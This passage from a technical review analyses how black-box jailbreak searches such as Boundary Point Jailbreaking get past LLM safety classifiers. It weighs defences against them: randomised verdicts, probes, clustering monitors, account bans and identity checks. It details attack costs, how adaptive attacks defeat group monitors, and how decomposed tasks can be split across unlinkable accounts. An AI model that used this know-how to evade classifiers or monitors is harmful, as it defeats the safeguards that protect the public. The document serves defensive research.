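The most important limit on the result is that AISI ran the attack on accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI had exempted from enforcement. Davies and colleagues say that an ordinary account would probably have been banned for triggering the classifier so often. They don't report what share of the queries the classifiers blocked, but if it was only one in 100, the Claude search would have produced 6,600 blocks. The experiment shows that a search can succeed with one bit of information per query. Whether an attacker could finish such a search on ordinary accounts depends on how well providers connect suspicious queries.

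The attack was also only partly automatic. BPJ gets past the classifier, but the main model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers overcame that training with a simple jailbreak that a person had found. They consider such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. That was probably true of the models they tested, but it may become less true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including multi-turn attacks that adapt to its answers. OpenAI ran those tests without the classifiers, so the results reflect the model's own resistance, which BPJ relied on a human to overcome.

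The $330 and $210 also leave out the months of research it took to invent the attack. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI had experienced engineers try to build it from the public paper and concluded that doing so would take substantial further work. Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with less time and smaller query budgets, and BPJ doesn't show that such attackers could now get past the classifiers.

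But an attacker has to develop the software only once. They could then run it again after every change to the classifier, for a few hundred dollars and however many accounts the attack needed. Davies and colleagues think sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring similar ideas, because the main one is fairly natural. They offer no direct evidence, but it is a reasonable assumption for a company to plan around.

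They also argue that companies can't patch BPJ like an ordinary software bug, because it exploits a general property of machine-learning classifiers. BPJ's success against two companies' classifiers supports this. The paper's mathematical analysis is weaker evidence. It describes conditions under which such a search should make progress, but it assumes an infinite pool of candidate attacks and exact measurements of how good each one is. The researchers present the analysis as a way to understand what can go right or wrong, not as a guarantee of success.

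The attack also assumes that the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same verdict on the same text. Davies and colleagues did not test classifiers with a large random element, so their result doesn't show whether randomness, one of the more obvious defenses, would disrupt the search.

### Three defences that judge one query at a time

After reproducing the attack, Anthropic looked at ways to make a stateless classifier harder to search against. An appendix to the paper summarises the findings in three sentences. Each is hedged with "may", and none gives success rates, query counts or false positive rates, so they are best read as suggestions for further tests.

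**Activation probes.** Anthropic found that classifiers built on probes may resist BPJ better than those that read text, possibly because text that fools a probe is harder to find. A separate classifier is a different network from the main model, so an attacker can look for text that confuses the classifier but that the model still understands. A probe reads the main model's own activations, so text that hides a harmful request from the probe may also keep the model from understanding and answering it.

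Davies and colleagues cite the original 2025 design for the Claude system they attacked, so their result is weak evidence of how the newer probe-based design would perform. Human testing of the newer design also leaves this uncertain, because testers sent only 198,000 queries to the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, less than a third of the number BPJ used on Sonnet 4.5.

The company also found that training a classifier on successful BPJ texts may help it detect new ones. This would work if the texts share a recognisable feature, such as their jumbled appearance. An attacker would then have to find a different kind of text, which might take longer. In 2023, training on human-written attacks gave almost no protection against GCG suffixes, but here the same method produces both the training examples and the new attacks, so there is more reason to expect the training to help. It would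 probably help least against an attacker who changes the method. Retraining during a search could also undo some of the attacker's progress, since improvements measured on the old classifier may not hold on the new one.

**Serving one of two classifiers at random.** Anthropic's third finding is that choosing randomly between two similarly trained classifiers may be more robust than using either alone, even if BPJ can beat each separately. When the two disagree about a text, the verdict can change from one query to the next, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a revision has helped.

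Random selection affects customers little, because its false positive rate is the average of the two classifiers' rates. Running both classifiers and blocking whatever either one flags would stop an attack that beats only one of them, but it would take twice the computation and block more harmless queries. With random selection, an attack that beats only one classifier still passes half the time, so an attacker who wants a single answer can try again. Random selection works better against longer tasks. If a task needs ten exchanges in a row and any block ends it, the same attack gets through 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or about once in 1,000 attempts.

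Two similarly trained classifiers may also have similar weaknesses, so one attack could beat both. In the image experiments of 2016, a picture altered to make one network give any wrong label usually fooled the others too. The defence should work better the more the two classifiers differ, but two good classifiers that fail in different ways are harder to train and maintain than two similar ones.

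### Random and delayed verdicts

A provider could add randomness more directly by sometimes reversing a classifier's verdict. Suppose a revision raises the share of test cases that pass by δ. If the provider reverses each verdict with probability *r*, the attacker sees an improvement of only (1 − 2*r*)δ. The number of queries needed to distinguish a real improvement from chance grows with the inverse square of its size, so as a rough guide the search becomes longer by a factor of

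1 / (1 − 2*r*)².

Reversing 10% of verdicts makes the search about 1.6 times as long, reversing 25% makes it four times as long, and reversing 40% makes it 25 times as long. At 25%, BPJ's search on Claude would cost about $1,300 instead of $330. No company would accept a 25% reversal rate, because it would block a quarter of its customers' harmless queries and let through a quarter of the harmful ones it had caught.

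Randomness makes more sense when a provider limits it to borderline queries, because a search like BPJ depends on them and most customers rarely send any. Choosing randomly between two classifiers has roughly this effect, since the verdict is random only where the two disagree. Biology and security researchers would be affected more than other customers because their ordinary work lies closer to the boundary. Even a large increase in queries might cost the attacker only a few thousand dollars more, so the main benefit would be the additional blocks, which give the provider more chances to notice the search.

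Delaying each verdict would slow the attack no matter how little the queries cost. An attacker can send many queries at once, but has to see the results of one round before planning the next. If every verdict arrived an hour late, a search that took 1,000 rounds would last about six weeks.

A user who receives an answer knows that the classifier allowed the query, so a provider can't delay the verdict without delaying the answer. A delay might be acceptable for long background jobs, but not for a chat. A provider could also pass suspicious requests to a weaker model without saying so. The attacker would then have to work out from the answer whether the classifier had triggered, but customers would sometimes get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic avoids this by identifying the model that answered.

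With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a pause that occurs when one of its activation classifiers (a kind of probe) triggers a second check. The pause is meant to keep harmful text from reaching the user during the check, but a pause short enough for ordinary conversation would hardly slow an automated search.

AISI says both companies have developed measures aimed specifically at BPJ and are still testing them with the institute. It thinks that improving individual classifiers may not be enough, and that providers should also look for suspicious patterns across many queries.

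### How long experts need

AISI also measures safeguards by how long its own specialists take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak that made the first system answer questions about biological misuse. Getting such answers from the second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

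Two systems are too few to establish a rate of improvement, and AISI doesn't name them or say whether they came from the same company. The 10-minute time is also partly due to someone else having already published a working attack. Still, a system that resists every published jailbreak is a real obstacle for people who can't invent their own, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

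The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public attack competition. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies had done on their defences. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

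The 2026 figures are also in hours, though they mostly concern cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to separate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing before the July launch, between which OpenAI fixed problems. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, and didn't seem to make the model less capable.

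AISI had much more information than an ordinary attacker in those rounds. It could see the exact policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and, in real time, the classifiers' labels. The tests therefore don't show how well GPT-5.6's activation classifiers would resist a search like BPJ, which gets only one bit of feedback per query. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

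Testers without that inside view have had a harder time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That is over 40 times the cost of BPJ's queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but BPJ's figure excludes the months of development and depends on accounts that would not be banned.

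## 2026: monitors that judge groups of similar queries

AISI's advice to look for suspicious patterns across many queries has a precedent in work on image classifiers. Attacks like the Boundary Attack send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for that pattern instead of trying to detect each altered picture separately.

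### Image classifiers that remember earlier queries

Chen and colleagues' system kept a history of each account's queries. A small neural network turned each picture into a list of 256 numbers, and it was trained to give similar-looking pictures similar lists. For each new picture, the system found the 50 earlier pictures from the same account with the closest lists and averaged their distances from the new one. If the average fell below a threshold, the system treated the query as part of an attack, and the provider could close the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the harmless pictures in their training set.

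The standard attacks still succeeded against the system, but they required many accounts or a lot of time. The Boundary Attack took about 14,700 queries to produce one altered picture and set off 288 detections, so an attacker would have needed roughly that many accounts. Chen and colleagues' best adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time, with an average of 97 detections. If the provider stored each query for 100 hours, an attacker who avoided each detection by waiting for the history to clear would have needed more than a year per picture.

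A monitor of this kind can't detect a transfer attack, because the attacker does all the searching on a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their monitor with adversarial training on examples prepared on other models, and presented the two as a single defence against both kinds of attack. Transferred attacks that aimed for any wrong label succeeded 59% to 74% of the time before this training and 14% to 16% after it. The new rate is close to the network's error rate on unaltered pictures, which the training raised from 7.8% to 14.6%.

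Keeping a separate history for each account works only if accounts are hard to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each query with the queries from every account. It reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 codes, most of which stay the same if someone alters the picture slightly. It rejects a query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one but doesn't close the account, so a mistake has little effect on a harmless customer. In tests it detected four of five attacks within two to six queries and the fifth, the Boundary Attack, within 40. None of the five succeeded, even when the attacker continued after the first rejection. Attackers who continued after rejection by the 2019 system succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

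These results did not hold up against later attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four such defences, three for images and one for malware detection. A monitor's rejections give the attacker information, and attacks designed to use it succeeded at least 99% of the time on every dataset where the defence rejected similar queries. The additional queries cost between $1 and $18. The 2019 system, which closed accounts, failed against ordinary attacks that had become more efficient since its publication. Some of these attacks needed only two or three accounts.

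Feng and colleagues found that making Blacklight stricter didn't help much. Raising its similarity threshold increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyzed the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives, and derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these monitors can detect.

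*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer monitor for attacks on images. The 2023 attack could defeat it only by adding so much noise to the image that the alteration was no longer hidden. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would face the same problem, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

### Why text is harder to group

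Someone attacking an image model must end up with a picture that still looks like the original, so many of their queries must resemble one another. But someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can reword the request freely, as long as the model still understands it, so a monitor has to compare queries by meaning. A small experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests how much this matters. A text version of Blacklight cut the success rate of a word-swapping attack on a film-review classifier from 100% to 0%, but their first attempt at an adaptive attack succeeded 78% of the time.

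The second difficulty is that harmless users often send similar queries too. Few people send an image classifier hundreds of nearly identical pictures, but a class of students may ask a language model about the same homework, and a business may run one template on thousands of documents. Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack, so the monitor also has to judge what a group of queries is for. Sabolić and colleagues point out that it must do this across all users' traffic, because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

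### How the monitor of Brown and colleagues works

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., May 2026) describes a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts as they happen. It addresses a related problem, in which an attacker divides a hacking task among many accounts so that each conversation looks like ordinary software work. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a case like this, in which attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against thirty targets. The company identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

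The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A language model that sees only the current conversation scores it for suspiciousness, from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content get similar vectors.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the average vector of each existing cluster (a group of related conversations). It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
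4. Each cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, in order of their scores.
5. If the new conversation is suspicious enough, or its cluster has gathered enough evidence from several sessions, a second language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

The similarity rule in the third step is short. If *e* is the new vector and c₁, …, c_M are the averages of the *M* clusters, the monitor finds the cluster *j* with the largest value of

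e · cⱼ,

and adds the conversation to it if that value is at least a threshold τ. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For vectors of length one, the answer is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose *e* is (0.8, 0.6) and there are two clusters, with averages (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6. With τ at 0.7 the conversation joins the first cluster, and with τ at 0.9 it starts a new one. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

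The monitor treats a cluster as having enough evidence when its highest suspicion scores add up to more than a threshold that Brown and colleagues set on separate data, and several earlier conversations score above a minimum. In a hypothetical example, one conversation that scores 0.5 may be too ambiguous to refuse, but five of them total 2.5 and would pass a threshold of 2. The second model then checks whether the conversations belong to one attack or only share a topic.

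Comparing a request with cluster averages also keeps the monitor fast. If a provider had stored a million conversations in 10,000 clusters, each new request would need 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch would take on the order of a trillion comparisons. The second model is much slower, but the monitor seldom calls it. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of a standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time.

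### What group monitoring caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 hacking tasks, each split into parts, among harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing assistants. They repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. Recall is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false positive rate in this test is the share of harmless conversations that had a refusal.

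| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Standard monitor | Group monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% recall at 2.72% false positives | 81.1% to 87.2% recall at 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | 55% recall at 1.47% | 65.8% recall at 1.47% |
| 100, with stricter settings | 85.0% recall at 9.01% | 85.0% recall at 4.30% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a provider could catch 11 percentage points more of the attacks at the same number of false alarms, or the same share of attacks with half as many false alarms. The group monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, often before the most damaging stages. The recall figures overstate protection, though, because one refusal counts as catching the whole attack even if the attacker then continues from another account.

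The false positive rates are too high for most businesses. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations, more than the number of harmful ones. Real attacks are presumably much rarer than one conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of group monitoring shrank as harmless traffic grew. A provider could probably do better, because both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and the test policy deliberately treated security-competition exercises as forbidden, although many providers would allow them.

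### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They knew how the monitor worked, could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, and could erase the monitor's memory and start again. An outside attacker would have far less knowledge and control.

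The exercise exposed two faults. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, so evidence built up slowly in each and the review came late. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which led to refusals of harmless requests. To fix these faults, Brown and colleagues had the monitor check a set of related clusters instead of only the closest one, and pass only the strongest evidence, without duplicates, to the second model.

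The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the attackers tried to mislead the second model with false information, and all 29 in which they split a task within a single conversation. These figures may not apply to the monitor's final version, since it changed during the exercise.

The monitor also caught many of the ordinary jailbreaks the attackers tried, which it hadn't been designed to detect. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try variations of it in several sessions and accounts, so the second model could process them together. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. These results were the first sign that a monitor built for divided-up tasks might also work against an iterative search like Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ).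 Brown and colleagues don't consider the original problem solved, since an attacker who works hard at disguise or has a strong jailbreak can still complete part of a task.

### The test against BPJ and PAIR

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues ran that test. They built their own version of the monitor, with GPT-5.6 Luna judging single queries and GPT-5.6 Terra judging clusters. Their version sends a cluster to the second model as soon as it contains five different queries, even if none looks suspicious, whereas the original sends a cluster only after suspicious queries appear in it. The second model reads up to eight queries from the cluster, starting with any that the first model blocked. If it classifies the cluster as an attack, the monitor refuses every later query that joins the cluster. Otherwise, the second model reviews the cluster again each time the cluster roughly doubles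 in size, so a cluster of 1,000 queries gets only eight reviews.

They tested the monitor on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, most of them chosen because they were difficult for BPJ. They counted an attack as successful if the monitor allowed a query containing the harmful request, whether or not a main model would have answered it. They adapted PAIR so that its only feedback was whether each query had been blocked.

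| | Single-query classifier | With group monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate** | | |
| BPJ, up to 250,000 queries per request | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, up to 9,600 queries per request | 80% | 9% |
| Prompts written without feedback, up to 4,800 per request | 60% | 11% |
| **Harmless queries blocked** | | |
| Share | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| Number per million | 3,500 | 35,000 |

Once the monitor has blocked the cluster that an attack's queries fall into, they all get the same verdict, which gives BPJ no further information to guide its search. This can happen early. On ten easier requests, the second model flagged each attack within its first five queries, and BPJ got none of the ten past the monitor in 30,000 queries. Against the single-query classifier, BPJ had succeeded on all ten within about 12,000.

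The prompts written without feedback did nearly as well as full PAIR against the single-query classifier, which fits the breakdown of PAIR's results in *LIAR*. Group monitoring also stopped most of these prompts, probably because many prompts built around one harmful request resemble one another, whether or not the attacker learns from the verdicts.

PAIR's 9% success rate depends on how much effort the attacker and defender make. With better instructions and settings, PAIR reached about 26% within the same query budget and 49% with ten times as many queries. Sabolić and colleagues then improved the single-query classifier's instructions, which reduced the stronger version of PAIR to 0% on 15 requests without blocking more harmless queries. PAIR's success rate also stayed low, at 7% to 13%, when three other models were used as the single-query classifier. BPJ also scored 0% against a second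 monitor, modelled on Clio, a system that groups conversations by written summaries to study how people use AI.

The attack tests contained no harmless traffic, which may have made detection easier. In a separate test with 5 to 50 harmless queries for each attack query, an attack's queries fell into about the same number of clusters across that range, and the false positive rate stayed at about 4%. A large provider would have far more harmless traffic than this test included.

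### The cost to harmless users

Group monitoring raised the number of harmless queries blocked from 3,500 to 35,000 per million. By comparison, Anthropic's probe-based system refused 500 queries per million in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The traffic and policies differed, but not enough to make a rate 70 times higher acceptable.

The real false positive rate would probably be even higher. Sabolić and colleagues measured it on 560,144 prompts from public chat collections, after removing everything that a strict automated judge didn't consider clearly harmless. This removed prompts that real customers do send, such as mild profanity and role-play templates, so they describe their false positive rates as a lower bound for a deployed monitor.

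An average of 3.5% also hides how unevenly the blocks would affect customers. A stateless classifier that wrongly blocks one question may well allow the next, but a group monitor that wrongly flags a cluster keeps refusing everyone whose questions land there. A few customers could be blocked from asking about their whole subject while most notice nothing. Clearing the blocks regularly, as Blacklight did with its fingerprints, would shorten the disruption but would also let a patient attacker start again.

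Changing the monitor's settings helps only to a limited extent. Lowering the similarity threshold merged more harmless queries into large clusters, which the second model then flagged, while raising it split an attack across many small clusters. Varying the minimum cluster size for review between 2 and 20 queries made little difference to false positives, although larger minimums required far fewer calls to the second model. Sabolić and colleagues suggest refining the second model's instructions but leave that to later work. Another option is to review only clusters that already contain suspicious queries, as Brown and colleagues do, but nobody has measured how that would change the results against BPJ.

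### Three aims, and attackers who adapt

A clustering-based monitor must put an attack's queries into the same group, or the second model cannot detect the pattern. It must then classify that group as an attack. It must also avoid blocking many harmless users, or the provider will have to turn it off. Sabolić and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that made monitors fail at all three tasks, with success rates of up to 100%.

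The monitors for image classifiers had a similar history, with near-perfect early results followed by attacks designed to defeat them. Group monitoring could still be worth having because it stopped the published attacks almost completely, so an attacker would have to develop a new one instead of running existing software. But the 0% for BPJ measures resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the monitor or doesn't adapt to it, and a capable attacker is unlikely to stay in that position for long.

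Sabolić and colleagues tested only monitors they had built, and they list several limits. General-purpose models with written instructions did all the judging, while companies such as Anthropic train classifiers for the task, so the results don't show how a trained classifier would perform in either role. The researchers didn't measure how much delay the monitor would add, how much storage it would need or how many calls it would make to the second model. Only one of the 35 requests fell into HarmBench's chemical and biological category, and it concerned an illegal drug, not the weapons that the strongest deployed classifiers were built to stop.

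### Trained grouping and other links between queries

Training a monitor on many examples of attack clusters could help it recognise new ones more reliably. Training could also help it group queries by what the sender is trying to achieve, whereas general embedding models group texts by subject.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained a model of this kind to catch harmful tasks divided into innocent-looking questions. Their dataset of 3.62 million requests included about 8,700 harmful goals, each split into several parts. During training, the model learned to give parts of the same harmful goal similar vectors and to keep the vectors of harmless requests away from them. TwinGate blocks a new request if its vector is very close to that of an earlier request from any user.

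On its own, this would block many people who ask about the same harmless subject. TwinGate therefore uses a second, ordinary embedding model to detect near-repeats of earlier requests and give them the same verdict. It caught more than 76% of harmful goals that weren't in the training data while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, and it reduced the success rate of simulated adaptive attacks to 18%. It typically blocked a task at the second or third part. When it required three matching requests before a block instead of one, the share of harmful goals caught fell to 51%.

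A false positive rate below 0.2% is much better than 3.5%, but the two tests used different traffic and attacks. TwinGate's test used tasks split into parts that look unlike one another, while BPJ sends many versions of the same request. The rule for near-repeats exists to protect harmless users, and Sun, Li and colleagues didn't test how it would treat an iterative search.

Evidence also suggests that a better measure of similarity won't be enough. The adaptive attacks by Sabolić and colleagues still worked when the monitor grouped queries by a safety classifier's internal representations instead of a general embedding. They also succeeded 94% of the time against the monitor modelled on Clio, which compares queries in three ways.

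Changing the model may not be enough to stop attacks that divide a task into parts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who send each part from an account that the provider can't connect to the others. The provider sees the same requests whether one person will combine the answers or several unconnected people each wanted one of them. The paper proves that if such an attacker can also retry and learn from allow-or-block verdicts, no monitor that relies on the requests and the visible account links can keep both attacks and false positives low.

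Their experiments used 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same work. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Each of the ten defences they tried either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. Feedback again helped attackers, raising their success rate from 47.2% with a fixed plan to 99.4% when they learned from the verdicts.

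This proof doesn't carry over directly to jailbreak searches, because each part of a divided-up task is a request the provider would willingly answer, while a BPJ query contains something harmful that a good enough classifier could detect. But the remedies Sun, Zhao and colleagues propose could apply to both: more reliable ways of linking accounts to people, a cost for each new identity, and control over how people use the answers. Sabolić and colleagues assumed that their monitor would receive only a stream of queries, with no account information, so a provider that knows who sent each query has evidence that their tests left out.

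## Limiting tries: accounts, identity checks and bans

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) needed 660,000 queries to get past the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI sent them from accounts that Anthropic had exempted from bans. Other attackers have to use accounts that the provider can slow down, suspend or close. These limits make a long search harder, but most of them also affect customers who have done nothing wrong.

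### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. At 60 queries a minute, one account would take about eight days to send 660,000 queries, while ten accounts would finish in under a day. Providers can't set the limit very low because many businesses send thousands of requests an hour. If an attacker has many accounts, a rate limit mainly gives the provider more time to notice the search and close the accounts.

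OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. One account sending about 66 queries a minute could send all 660,000 queries in seven days, so this process might not stop a fast search. OpenAI can act sooner in some cases. It blocks an individual user completely when it is highly confident of a violation, and its *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access once suspicious activity passes set thresholds.

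Google automatically scans use of its Gemini API, and its staff may review a project that consistently looks suspicious. On Google Cloud, Google may ask the customer for an explanation first, and can suspend or end access if the abuse is severe or keeps happening. These policies don't specify how many flags lead to a ban, probably because an attacker could stay just below a published number.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with a reported 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The total covers every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported location, so it doesn't show how many people were searching for jailbreaks. It does suggest that accounts are easy to open, since Anthropic could not otherwise have banned so many in six months.

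### What a search would cost in accounts

Suppose the classifiers flag half of the 660,000 queries and the provider bans an account after 50 flags. Each account then lasts about 100 queries, so the search uses up 6,600 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts cost $6,600, which is 20 times the $330 cost of the queries. After a ban, the attacker can continue from the next account with the best text found so far.

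In general, for *Q* queries, a flagged share *f*, a ban after *b* flags and a price *a* per account, the accounts cost

a · Q · f / b.

The table keeps *Q* at 660,000 and *f* at one half. The prices are assumptions, not market rates.

| Ban after | Accounts used | At $0.10 each | At $1 each | At $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flags | 33,000 | $3,300 | $33,000 | $660,000 |
| 50 flags | 6,600 | $660 | $6,600 | $132,000 |
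| 500 flags | 660 | $66 | $660 | $13,200 |
| 5,000 flags | 66 | $7 | $66 | $1,320 |

If the provider bans accounts after 50 flags, an attacker spends more on accounts than on queries once each account costs more than 5 cents. Raising the limit to 5,000 flags means that accounts at $1 each add only $66. The number of accounts needed depends just as much on the share of queries flagged, which AISI didn't publish. If the classifiers flagged only 1% of the queries, the attacker would use up 132 accounts under the 50-flag limit instead of 6,600.

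Banning accounts on the number of flags alone would also catch busy customers. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's probe-based system, a business that sent 100,000 harmless queries a month could collect 50 flags in that time. The share of queries flagged distinguishes attackers from busy customers much better. If the provider instead banned any account with five flags in 100 consecutive queries, and false flags were independent, the business would almost never reach that limit, while the attacker would lose each account after about ten queries and use up 66,000 accounts.

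The attacker could respond by adding harmless queries. Keeping to four flags in every 100 queries would take 8.25 million queries and cost about $4,100 at the price AISI paid. The rate limit would also slow the attack, because one account sending 60 queries a minute would need more than three months.

The rule is much harsher on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. A virologist whose questions trigger the classifier 5% of the time would have a better than even chance of being banned within 100 queries. The provider could loosen the rule for everyone or verify the virologist's identity.

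### Linking related accounts

Bans work better when the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person, for example from shared payment details, timing or similar requests. If it links the attacker's accounts in groups of ten and closes a whole group after 50 flags in total, the search in the first example uses up 66,000 accounts instead of 6,600.

A provider must store earlier queries to link accounts by what they send. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' storage for prompts and answers from the Fable and Mythos models. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days.

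Thirty days should be long enough to notice even a slow search. An attacker spreading 660,000 queries over a year would still send about 54,000 in any 30-day period, and at the flagged share assumed above, 27,000 of them would trigger a classifier. The provider would also have a year to retrain the classifier. But if the attacker divides the queries among hundreds of accounts with nothing obvious in common, the provider has to compare the queries themselves. The clustering monitors tested in 2026 do this, but they produce many more false positives.

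### Identity checks and vetted access

An identity check makes each new account harder to get. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. An attacker who needed 6,600 verified accounts would need 6,600 people or sets of convincing documents. *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks, which Anthropic is introducing for certain capabilities and as part of routine account checks.

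Neither company verifies every user. OpenAI may require verification for particular models or features, and someone who fails can continue with the access they already have. If the same classifier guards both a model that requires verification and one that doesn't, an attacker could search for a working attack on the second model and would need a verified account only to use it on the first.

For the most sensitive work, providers also ask what the customer does. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Approved customers have fewer requests blocked, or get access to models that are unavailable to others.

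| Level of access | Who can apply | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Verification and multi-factor login |
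| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Verification and additional security controls |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

These programmes let a provider keep strict classifiers on public models without stopping all legitimate security work. For instance, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol for Blue members, but keeps standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models for everyone except approved Red customers. OpenAI says it has approved about 2,000 organisations for Daybreak.

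A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so both companies also try to protect the accounts themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* makes some members' API keys expire every seven days and requires those members to stop using such keys by 15 December 2026. It also requires data retention by default so that Anthropic can look for misuse among approved members. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. According to the same help page, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected and asked their owners to apply again.

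Vetted access for biology developed similarly. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder beneficial research, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checking their governance, biosafety and security. Eligible organisations worldwide have also been able to apply since September for OpenAI's specialised life sciences model, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In August, Anthropic was still working with the US government on a way to let life scientists use its Mythos-class models. It now invites them to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

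Vetting excludes some legitimate users. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic's eligibility depends partly on whether it can confirm who an organisation is and what it does. Independent security researchers can get only the lowest level of access in either programme, so the public classifiers are still their main obstacle.

### Tasks split into permissible requests

Bans depend on detecting misuse, but an attacker who splits a harmful task into permissible parts across unconnected accounts may never trigger a classifier. Sun, Zhao and colleagues worked out how well any monitor could perform against this kind of attack.

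An ideal defender with unlimited computing power would see every request so far, know which accounts the provider can link, and know exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. The only thing it wouldn't know is who will combine the answers outside the service. No real monitor working from the same requests and account information can do better.

Suppose a harmful task has three parts, and harmless users request the same three parts 10, 20 and 40 times. The attacker sends one request for each part. If nothing distinguishes those requests from the harmless ones, the cheapest way to stop the attack for certain is to block all requests for the first part, which means refusing ten harmless ones. Doing this only half the time costs five refusals on average, and the attack then succeeds half the time. For a set of tasks, the lowest attack success rate the ideal defender can guarantee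 is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

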